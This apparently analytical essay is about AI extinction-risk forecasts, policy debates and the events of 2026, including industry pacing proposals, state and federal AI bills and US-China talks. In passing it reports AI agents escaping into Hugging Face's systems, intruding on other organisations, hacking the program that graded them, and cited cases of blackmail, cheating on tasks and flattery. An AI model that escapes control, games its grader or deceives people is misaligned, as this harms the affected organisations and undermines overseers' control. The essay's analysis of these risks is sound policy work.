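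Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of an earlier round of AI Impacts' survey, and some suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Katja Grace answered the second point in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the 2023 survey. Her invitation went to about 20,000 people and mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 15% took part, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Those who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of very capable machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else.

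This makes it unlikely that a few enthusiasts produced the result. It also means that many respondents had hardly considered the question before taking the survey, which took about 15 minutes. Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She values them because they refute the old claim that nobody who works on AI is worried, and because governments that ignore such guesses will act on other guesses instead. Neither reason depends on the exact figure, which varies widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer at a public event at Harvard was around 50% before the speakers began.

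### What can a government do with such numbers?

The usual method is to multiply the probability by what is at stake. Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone this century is 3%, and a policy would remove a tenth of it. The policy would lower each person's chance of dying this way by 0.3 percentage points. Across 340 million Americans, that would save about a million lives on average. American transport regulators value a life at about $13 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

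| Risk from AI this century | American lives saved, on average, by removing a tenth of it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (upper quartile of AI experts) | 4.1 million | $53 trillion |
| 3% (median AI expert) | 1 million | $13 trillion |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 129,000 | $1.7 trillion |
| One in a million | 34 | $440 million |

A $10 billion programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be well worth the money on any of the forecasters' figures, so the government wouldn't have to decide whom to believe. A slowdown with the same effect that took one percentage point off American growth for ten years would cost roughly $16 trillion over those years. That would be well worth it if the risk is 12%, slightly too expensive at 3% and far too expensive at 0.38%. The unreliability of the estimates is therefore a serious problem only for expensive policies. A longer slowdown might remove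 far more than a tenth of the risk, but that is also a guess.

Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem. Someone who gives equal weight to an expert who says 12% and one who says 0.25% should use about 6%, and nearly all of that comes from the first expert. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when estimates differ by such large factors, and prefers to show the whole range. The average is still correct for an expected-value calculation, but a minister should know how heavily it depends on one opinion.

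Counting future generations would multiply every row of the table by an enormous number, so even a one-in-a-million risk would justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager and are glad that few policymakers use it.

The calculation also requires an estimate of how much a particular policy would change the risk, which the forecasters weren't asked for. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why this is harder to estimate for AI than for asteroids. An astronomer can estimate the danger from an asteroid if people do nothing, then subtract how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI poses no danger if people do nothing, because people have to build it. Companies also work on making their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them, so it is unclear what "no safety policy" would mean.

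Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would increase the risk, which would make every figure in the table negative. Another commenter pointed out that if the future is as uncertain as they say, they can't be confident that restrictions would backfire either. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter thought such policies should also be good enough if the risk is high.

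### Can anyone test the case for doom?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats an AI's bad behaviour as evidence for their theory but doesn't count its good behaviour against it. Barnett and his co-founders compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies is trying to poison the office. Most conceivable reasons for sharing cookies might be sinister, they argue, but nobody suspects a colleague without specific evidence.

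They also think Yudkowsky and Soares misread the bad behaviour they do cite, such as blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and flattery. These are human faults, as one would expect from a machine trained on human writing. A commenter replied that human faults would be bad enough, since people already disagree about what they want, and giving any one of them the power of a superintelligence could be a disaster.

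The cookie comparison is unfair in one respect. People trust colleagues because they have known many other people, hardly any of whom are poisoners. A company has also trained its AI to be pleasant, so the AI is more like a salesman on commission who brings cookies. The salesman may well be kind, but his cookies are weaker evidence of kindness than a colleague's.

Barnett and his co-founders are more convincing when they doubt, as MacAskill does, that there will be only one real test. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but far from able to conquer the world, and they expect AI to stay in that position for a long time. But nobody has tested this optimistic claim either, so if an untested decisive step makes a theory unfit for policy, both theories are unfit.

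People can test the steps before that. Barnett and his co-founders will look right if faults become rarer as models improve, even when the models have no reason to suspect that anyone is watching, while Yudkowsky and Soares will look right if faults become rarer only under observation. The escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 was evidence against the claim that AI is steadily getting more controllable, but the agents were breaking rules to complete a task, not plotting to kill anyone.

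### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that warnings about superintelligence help the powerful by drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. His examples are an algorithm that directs an Amazon warehouse worker's movements and automated weapons that target a Palestinian's neighbourhood. He writes that these people's suffering is real while superintelligence "remains theoretical", yet governments set up task forces on hypothetical future systems and leave workers with outdated protections.

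The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms, such as biased systems, or about AI's benefits. All then said how much various dangers worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. People were still much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

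This is good evidence that people can hold both worries at once. It fits a poll that Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, in which eight in ten Americans wanted their government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control.

But Hoes and Gilardi studied the public, not governments. People can become more worried about superintelligence without worrying less about other harms, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on warehouse workers. O'Sullivan could therefore be right about legislators even though the experiments contradict him about the public, but he would need evidence that legislators would otherwise have protected the workers. Companies were already using software to time warehouse workers' breaks when very few politicians had heard of superintelligence,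 and legislators did little about it. Some measures also help with both problems. For example, inspectors who can examine an AI company's records can look for both bias and dangerous abilities.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

AI companies say that their products could be extraordinarily dangerous but keep building them, which makes many people suspicious. Some suspect that the warnings are advertising, because they make the products sound powerful. Others suspect that the companies want to distract people from plagiarism and water use. Still others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that protect it from competition. If every developer had to spend $20 million on safety tests, for example, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, while a start-up with five employees would have to close.

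In his October 2026 essay, Alexander calls all these stories clearly false, for three reasons. The first is that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. Most of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey were academics. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the danger, while LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, isn't worried. Several people gave up money so they could speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million of OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

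Alexander's second reason is that the companies' leaders were worried before they founded them. Dario Amodei debated the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations would cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

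The third reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Tobacco and oil companies understood their commercial interests, and they spent decades playing down the dangers of their products. A company that tells governments its whole industry may need to slow down is inviting them to cut its revenue.

This refutes the idea that companies invented the danger to sell software, but it doesn't rule out regulatory capture, which doesn't require anyone to lie. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because they wanted the Sunday trade. Marc Andreessen has applied the comparison to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and company bosses as the bootleggers. One person can also be both, since Amodei may have been sincere since 2013 and still find it easiest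 to believe in the rules that suit Anthropic. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote in the discussion of *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that people who want regulation to prevent extinction had not thought much about how capture might make extinction more likely.

Asking what a proposed rule would do is more useful than asking what its supporters feel. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. A slowdown that applied only to the most advanced models would restrict the signatories' own employers first and give smaller rivals time to catch up. A licence that only the three largest companies could obtain would instead favour those companies and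 hold back smaller rivals. A suspicious reader should therefore welcome the slowdown and oppose the licence, even if the same people asked for both.

### Who should decide?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, criticised the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They wrote that its most influential approach combined transhumanism, a form of utilitarianism that adds up everyone's welfare, and the belief that the far future matters most. Few people hold all three views. They thought it was "undemocratic and philosophically tenuous" to tie a subject that affects all of humanity to the beliefs of a powerful minority. They said afterwards that they had lost friends and mentors over the paper, in part because of disagreements over whether it would cost them funding.

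Bostrom's calculations showed that the best time to launch a superintelligence depends on one's values. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive might launch it decades earlier than someone who cares about humanity's survival. Experts can explain this difference, but their expertise doesn't give them the right to choose between those values for eight billion people. Cremer and Kemp wanted a wider range of people and values in the field, and democratic judgement of the policies it recommends.

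O'Sullivan thinks the heads of AI companies benefit most from the present arrangement. He says they have cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions made by very few people. Maréchal (2026) goes further in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*. She describes an "AI cult" of billionaires who want to automate human labour and replace democracy with their own rule, and she asks why the economy should depend on such beliefs. Her main example is Elon Musk. She notes that when SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, it relied heavily on the claim that the industry was about to create general AI or superintelligence.

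Maréchal has a strong case against a company that builds a superintelligence on its own authority. Her case is much weaker against someone who wants a legislature to forbid building one, because that person isn't trying to take a decision away from the public.

Many voters seem to want at least a slowdown. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026.

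| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly? | 59% yes |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | What should companies do about the speed of AI development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, September | What should companies do until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, September | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% yes |
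| The Economist/YouGov, October | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 71% yes |

Most Democrats agreed in all four polls with results by party, and most Republicans agreed in three. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half also wanted to slow or stop the most advanced development. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

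The polls are better evidence of public support for slowing AI down than of support for the rationalists' full programme. Support for stopping was 30% when the question mentioned evaluating safety and 12% when it didn't. None of the questions mentioned inspectors in data centres, airstrikes on countries that cheat, or the possible downsides of a slowdown. People may also want AI to slow down because they fear for their jobs. The polls also covered only Americans, who are about 4% of humanity.

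Narayanan and Kapoor object on principle even to a pause that has popular support. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must prove their case. But a company that launches a superintelligence also imposes a risk on people because of a belief they can reasonably reject, that the machine is safe. Countries disagree about where the burden of proof should lie, and they vary it by product. Anyone may sell a new chair without permission, but the maker of a new drug must first show that it is safe and effective. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle doesn't settle which of these rules should apply to a superintelligence.

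### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offered their own basis for policy in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did and to take about as long to spread. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has to go through the same stages, in which researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and institutions slowly learn to use them. Faster invention doesn't speed up the later stages much, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In one 2024 survey, 40% of American adults said they had used generative AI, but they used it in at most 3.5% of working hours.

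Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a superintelligence would automatically have power. People give a system power when they connect it to a bank account or a power station. They can refuse to connect it, or they can limit its access, monitor it and keep a way to shut it down. None of these controls requires a perfectly aligned machine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to use them because customers won't buy a system they can't control, and expect regulators to require them where that incentive is missing.

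This view leads to a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm that nobody can fully predict. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so improving email filters makes more sense than trying to build a model that never helps a thief. Governments would strengthen computer security, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents and train officials who understand AI. They would not try to restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies and a single failure could do damage everywhere.

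Policymakers who plan around superintelligence are trying to prevent one event that nobody could recover from. Planning for resilience instead means assuming that people will recover, and it is the better choice if they will.

The gap has narrowed somewhat. In a September 2025 guide to their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant or predictable. Two months later, they and several of the people behind *AI 2027*, including Alexander, published a list in *Asterisk* of points they agreed on. Both sides accepted that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, that companies should be more open, and that governments should watch for secret bursts of AI self-improvement. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a system that matched people at essentially everything, and that such a system wouldn't be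 normal if it arrived soon. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how likely it was to arrive soon.

### How the events of 2026 bear on it

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory allows for very fast progress in methods, so the AI-written proofs of November 2026 don't refute it. But their confidence that the whole process will take decades depends on people remaining the slowest part of it, and this assumption is less secure than it was. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. Hospitals would still adopt new tools slowly, but an AI company could adopt them in an afternoon, because its own staff build and use them and no regulator has to approve their use.

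The year's events counted more heavily against the claim that companies will keep their systems under control because doing so is profitable. Hendrix notes that agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all intruded on other organisations' systems. These companies are among the richest and most safety-conscious in the industry, and they had strong commercial reasons to avoid the embarrassment. Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that nobody died, and that the companies disclosed what had happened and could then fix the faults, which is how aviation became safe. Both readings are reasonable. The incidents show that failures come with warnings while AI is at its present strength, but that the warnings come after the system has already escaped.

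Resilience works as long as a society survives its mistakes and has time to learn from them. A government that isn't sure it will have that time could improve its computer security and incident reporting now, while also working out how to count chips and verify a slowdown, without yet ordering one. This would cost very little compared with a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor might object that officials tend to use any power they have, and that inspectors who can see into every data centre are themselves a danger. But the verification tools could take years to develop, and a government that waits until it is certain it needs them will probably not have them in time.

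## How has the project shaped law and company policy?

In early 2023 hardly any government had a policy on superintelligence. By December 2026 three American states had passed laws on the most advanced AI, members of Congress had proposed three federal laws, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for limits on their own industry. Rationalists and effective altruists did much to bring the subject to officials' attention, but most of the enacted rules would also make sense to someone who considers superintelligence unrealistic.

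### Fellows and advisers

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays technology specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had helped fund the institute, and that its specialists were working in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and for congressional committees that handle AI. That December he reported that RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy during the year, and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the government about safety tests on any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

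Critics feared that Horizon's fellows would focus lawmakers on the risk of human extinction at the expense of bias and privacy, and would promote licensing rules that favoured the largest companies. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies: it had given money to OpenAI, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy answered that Horizon was a separate organisation that ran its own programme. Horizon said that it took no positions on policy and let its fellows form their own.

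The American Association for the Advancement of Science has paid for experts to work in Congress since 1973. But Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the research that its own fellows were likely to read. An official who consulted a fellow, a think tank and a campaign group might therefore hear from three recipients of the same foundation's money without knowing it. That is a good reason for fellows to disclose who pays them, though it doesn't show that their advice was bad. President Trump revoked Biden's order, the clearest result of that advice, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

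In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead a new £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. Two months earlier Hogarth had written in the Financial Times that governments should slow the race to "God-like AI". Paul Christiano advised the taskforce, which is now the AI Security Institute and tests companies' models. In November Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a non-binding declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

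### Calls for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Max Tegmark leads, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build one safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported doing so. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

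The prohibition might end in fifty years or never, so people who want a superintelligence in fifty years and people who never want one could both sign the statement. This vagueness also attracted Rice and Bannon. The statement gave no test for scientific agreement, no way to measure public support and no means of enforcement. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, complained that nobody could turn it into policy. Scientific agreement may also be hard to reach under a prohibition, since scientists might need to study systems close to superintelligence before they could agree on how to control one.

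A month later MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty that filled in many of those details. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of a common estimate for GPT-4's training. It would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and leave smaller ones alone. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, would have to keep the chips where inspectors could watch them.

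Sixteen H100s, the largest private cluster the draft permits, would need about five years of continuous work at typical efficiency to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so their owner couldn't easily break it in secret. Better training methods would make the limit less effective. If training became three times as efficient every year, after two years a run one-ninth the size would produce the same model. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, though inspectors would find this research much harder to detect than a building full of chips. MIRI's researchers thought their treaty would work if governments adopted it at once, but admitted that the political will to do so didn't exist.

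### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends. The announcement had 115 million views by the next day, when Mills (2026) interviewed him for *Scoop*. Coxon left after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but that is a poor reason to suspect him, since he was warning about the whole industry.

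Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that it would later, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". He also thought that people sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead. His resignation was therefore evidence of what insiders believe, not of wrongdoing by Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger said this despite having a strong reason to protect his employer's reputation.

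Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that agents had escaped from OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, which alarmed him. They had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet.

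His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second may need help from governments, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel under competition law.

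Amodei insisted that pacing doesn't mean halting. He thought the pause people had asked for in 2023 made little sense, because studying the weak models of that time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models were worth studying, so an extra year or two would now be useful. This is the same reasoning as Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and it also justifies Anthropic's own conduct before September 2026.

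Sam Altman and Elon Musk both supported Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but asked why the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even someone sincere has an interest in a pace that keeps him in the lead. But the use of outside evaluators in the first step partly addresses Karpf's objection, provided that the company doesn't pick them and they can publish what they find.

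In Congress, the resignation revived interest in several bills. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their plan for a federal programme to assess AI systems, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also from opposite parties, wanted to require a "kill switch" that a person could operate. Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence. Senators from both parties expected none of these to pass soon, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democrat. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.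 The speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act on AI before its imminent six-week recess.

Trump went further on 14 September, writing that AI "taking over the World" was a "HOAX" and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Scott Alexander later cited the same unusual behaviour as evidence that the companies were sincere.

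### Who promoted the backlash?

Hostile posts about AI safety also multiplied after Coxon resigned. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X. He identified dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Each had existed before the resignation and became much more common immediately after it.

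Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with an interest in the outcome. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, political groups connected to the AI industry such as Leading the Future, and the White House, which shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also found that some people with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, including a few on the left who think the fear of AI is industry hype.

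This is good evidence that industry groups and the White House amplified the backlash, but weaker evidence that they organised it. Johnston looked for accounts that promoted the attacks, so he can't say what share of all the criticism came from the industry. Thousands of annoyed people posting independently after a famous resignation would also produce a sudden rise. Johnston has a side in the dispute too, since he runs the Midas Project, which campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings.

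### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an agreement with six AI companies about controlling it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

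The accord has since gained a little more force. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* that the White House has also considered making the accord's commitments binding.

An executive order also renamed AI "Super Intelligence" throughout the federal government (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The term may now mean an ordinary chatbot in federal documents, so the accord doesn't commit the government to any view about machines that outperform the best humans.

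### How would anyone measure a limit?

Companies that want to agree on a limit need something to measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives each word that actually comes next a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing blindly among four words. Pachocki thinks that most other techniques only make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He published OpenAI's own figures, although they help its competitors.

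Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models released since 2022. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If companies had agreed in February to stop when the logarithm had fallen by another 0.1, they would have reached that limit in about four and a half years at the old rate, but in less than eight months at the new one.

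On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned Pachocki's idea into a proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build a superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

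Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought perplexity alone would make a bad limit. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well, and perplexity doesn't measure what the model learns from that.

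凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, the logarithm of perplexity, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thought companies could cheat by training a model in a way that worsened its perplexity without making it weaker. His third objection was that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Flawed reinforcement learning tasks had contributed to some of the recent incidents.

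Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would escape such a limit by studying models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be useful, since a danger two years away would then be four years away, but it is much less than the word "limit" suggests.

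Kaplan also wants companies to track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. For example, a model that can evade monitoring may also be able to hide that ability.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's proposal and asked for legislation. Amodei wants risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and a slower pace overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. The complaint matters for the law because companies need to stop, not just be audited,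 if they don't know how to make a superintelligence safe even when they are careful.

### What each measure assumes

The state laws require much less than the companies' leaders call for. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for an American state.

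The movement has influenced these laws, though people can support them without believing in superintelligence. SB 53 requires companies to plan for catastrophic risks, including a model escaping its developer's control or helping with weapons of mass destruction. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored an earlier, more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers for catastrophes and required them to be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

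The three federal proposals of December 2026 would require more. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in what a company would have to do first.

| Measure | Main requirement | What a supporter has to believe | Does that depend on superintelligence? |
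|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Published frameworks, incident reports | AI companies can cause serious harm | No |
| SB 315 | Yearly independent audits as well | Companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own safety | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | The same | No |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent evaluations, no binding safety standards | A model could be too dangerous to release, for example because it helps hackers | No |
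| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | That danger is likely enough to check every advanced model first | No |
| SAFE AI Act, most of it | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability | The same, and testing should start before a company uses a model internally | Mostly not |
| SAFE AI Act, limits on growth | Power to cap how fast abilities or computing power grow | AI could improve faster than people can make it safe | Mostly |
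| OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for pacing | Agreed limits on ability or speed | People could lose control of AI | Mostly |
| 2025 statement, Sanders's bill, MIRI's draft treaty | A prohibition | Superintelligence is possible, and nobody yet knows how to build one safely | Yes |

The answers include the word "mostly" because a person could want slower AI for other reasons, such as giving workers time to find new jobs. But that person would care more about how fast businesses adopt AI than about a model's perplexity, and would have little reason to stop AI from doing AI research inside a laboratory.

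All the measures in the table that are now law are in the first two rows. The SAFE AI Act is the first federal bill to deal directly with the speed of progress, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. It is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after the bill passed, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Amodei's fear about a swarm of agents concerned the next 6 to 12 months, before most of those measures would take effect.

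The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version would instead leave stronger state laws in place, a change that may matter as much as the new powers. Both of its rivals would also leave those laws in place. Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. There is a good reason to override state law, since fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, but a weak federal law that did so could leave the public less protected than before.

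### Washington and Beijing

A limit in one country would do little about a superintelligence built in another. In September 2026, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other, but it wouldn't restrict what either builds.

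Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The Chinese account, as reported by the journalist Catherine Thorbecke, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

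The United States and China have put a narrower principle in writing. When President Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, the White House published their shared view that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more, including drones that choose their own targets. But it has no text, so either government could later say that a human was "involved" because a general had approved the software a year earlier. "Human control" is just as vague, since a country racing to build a superintelligence could say it intended to control it.
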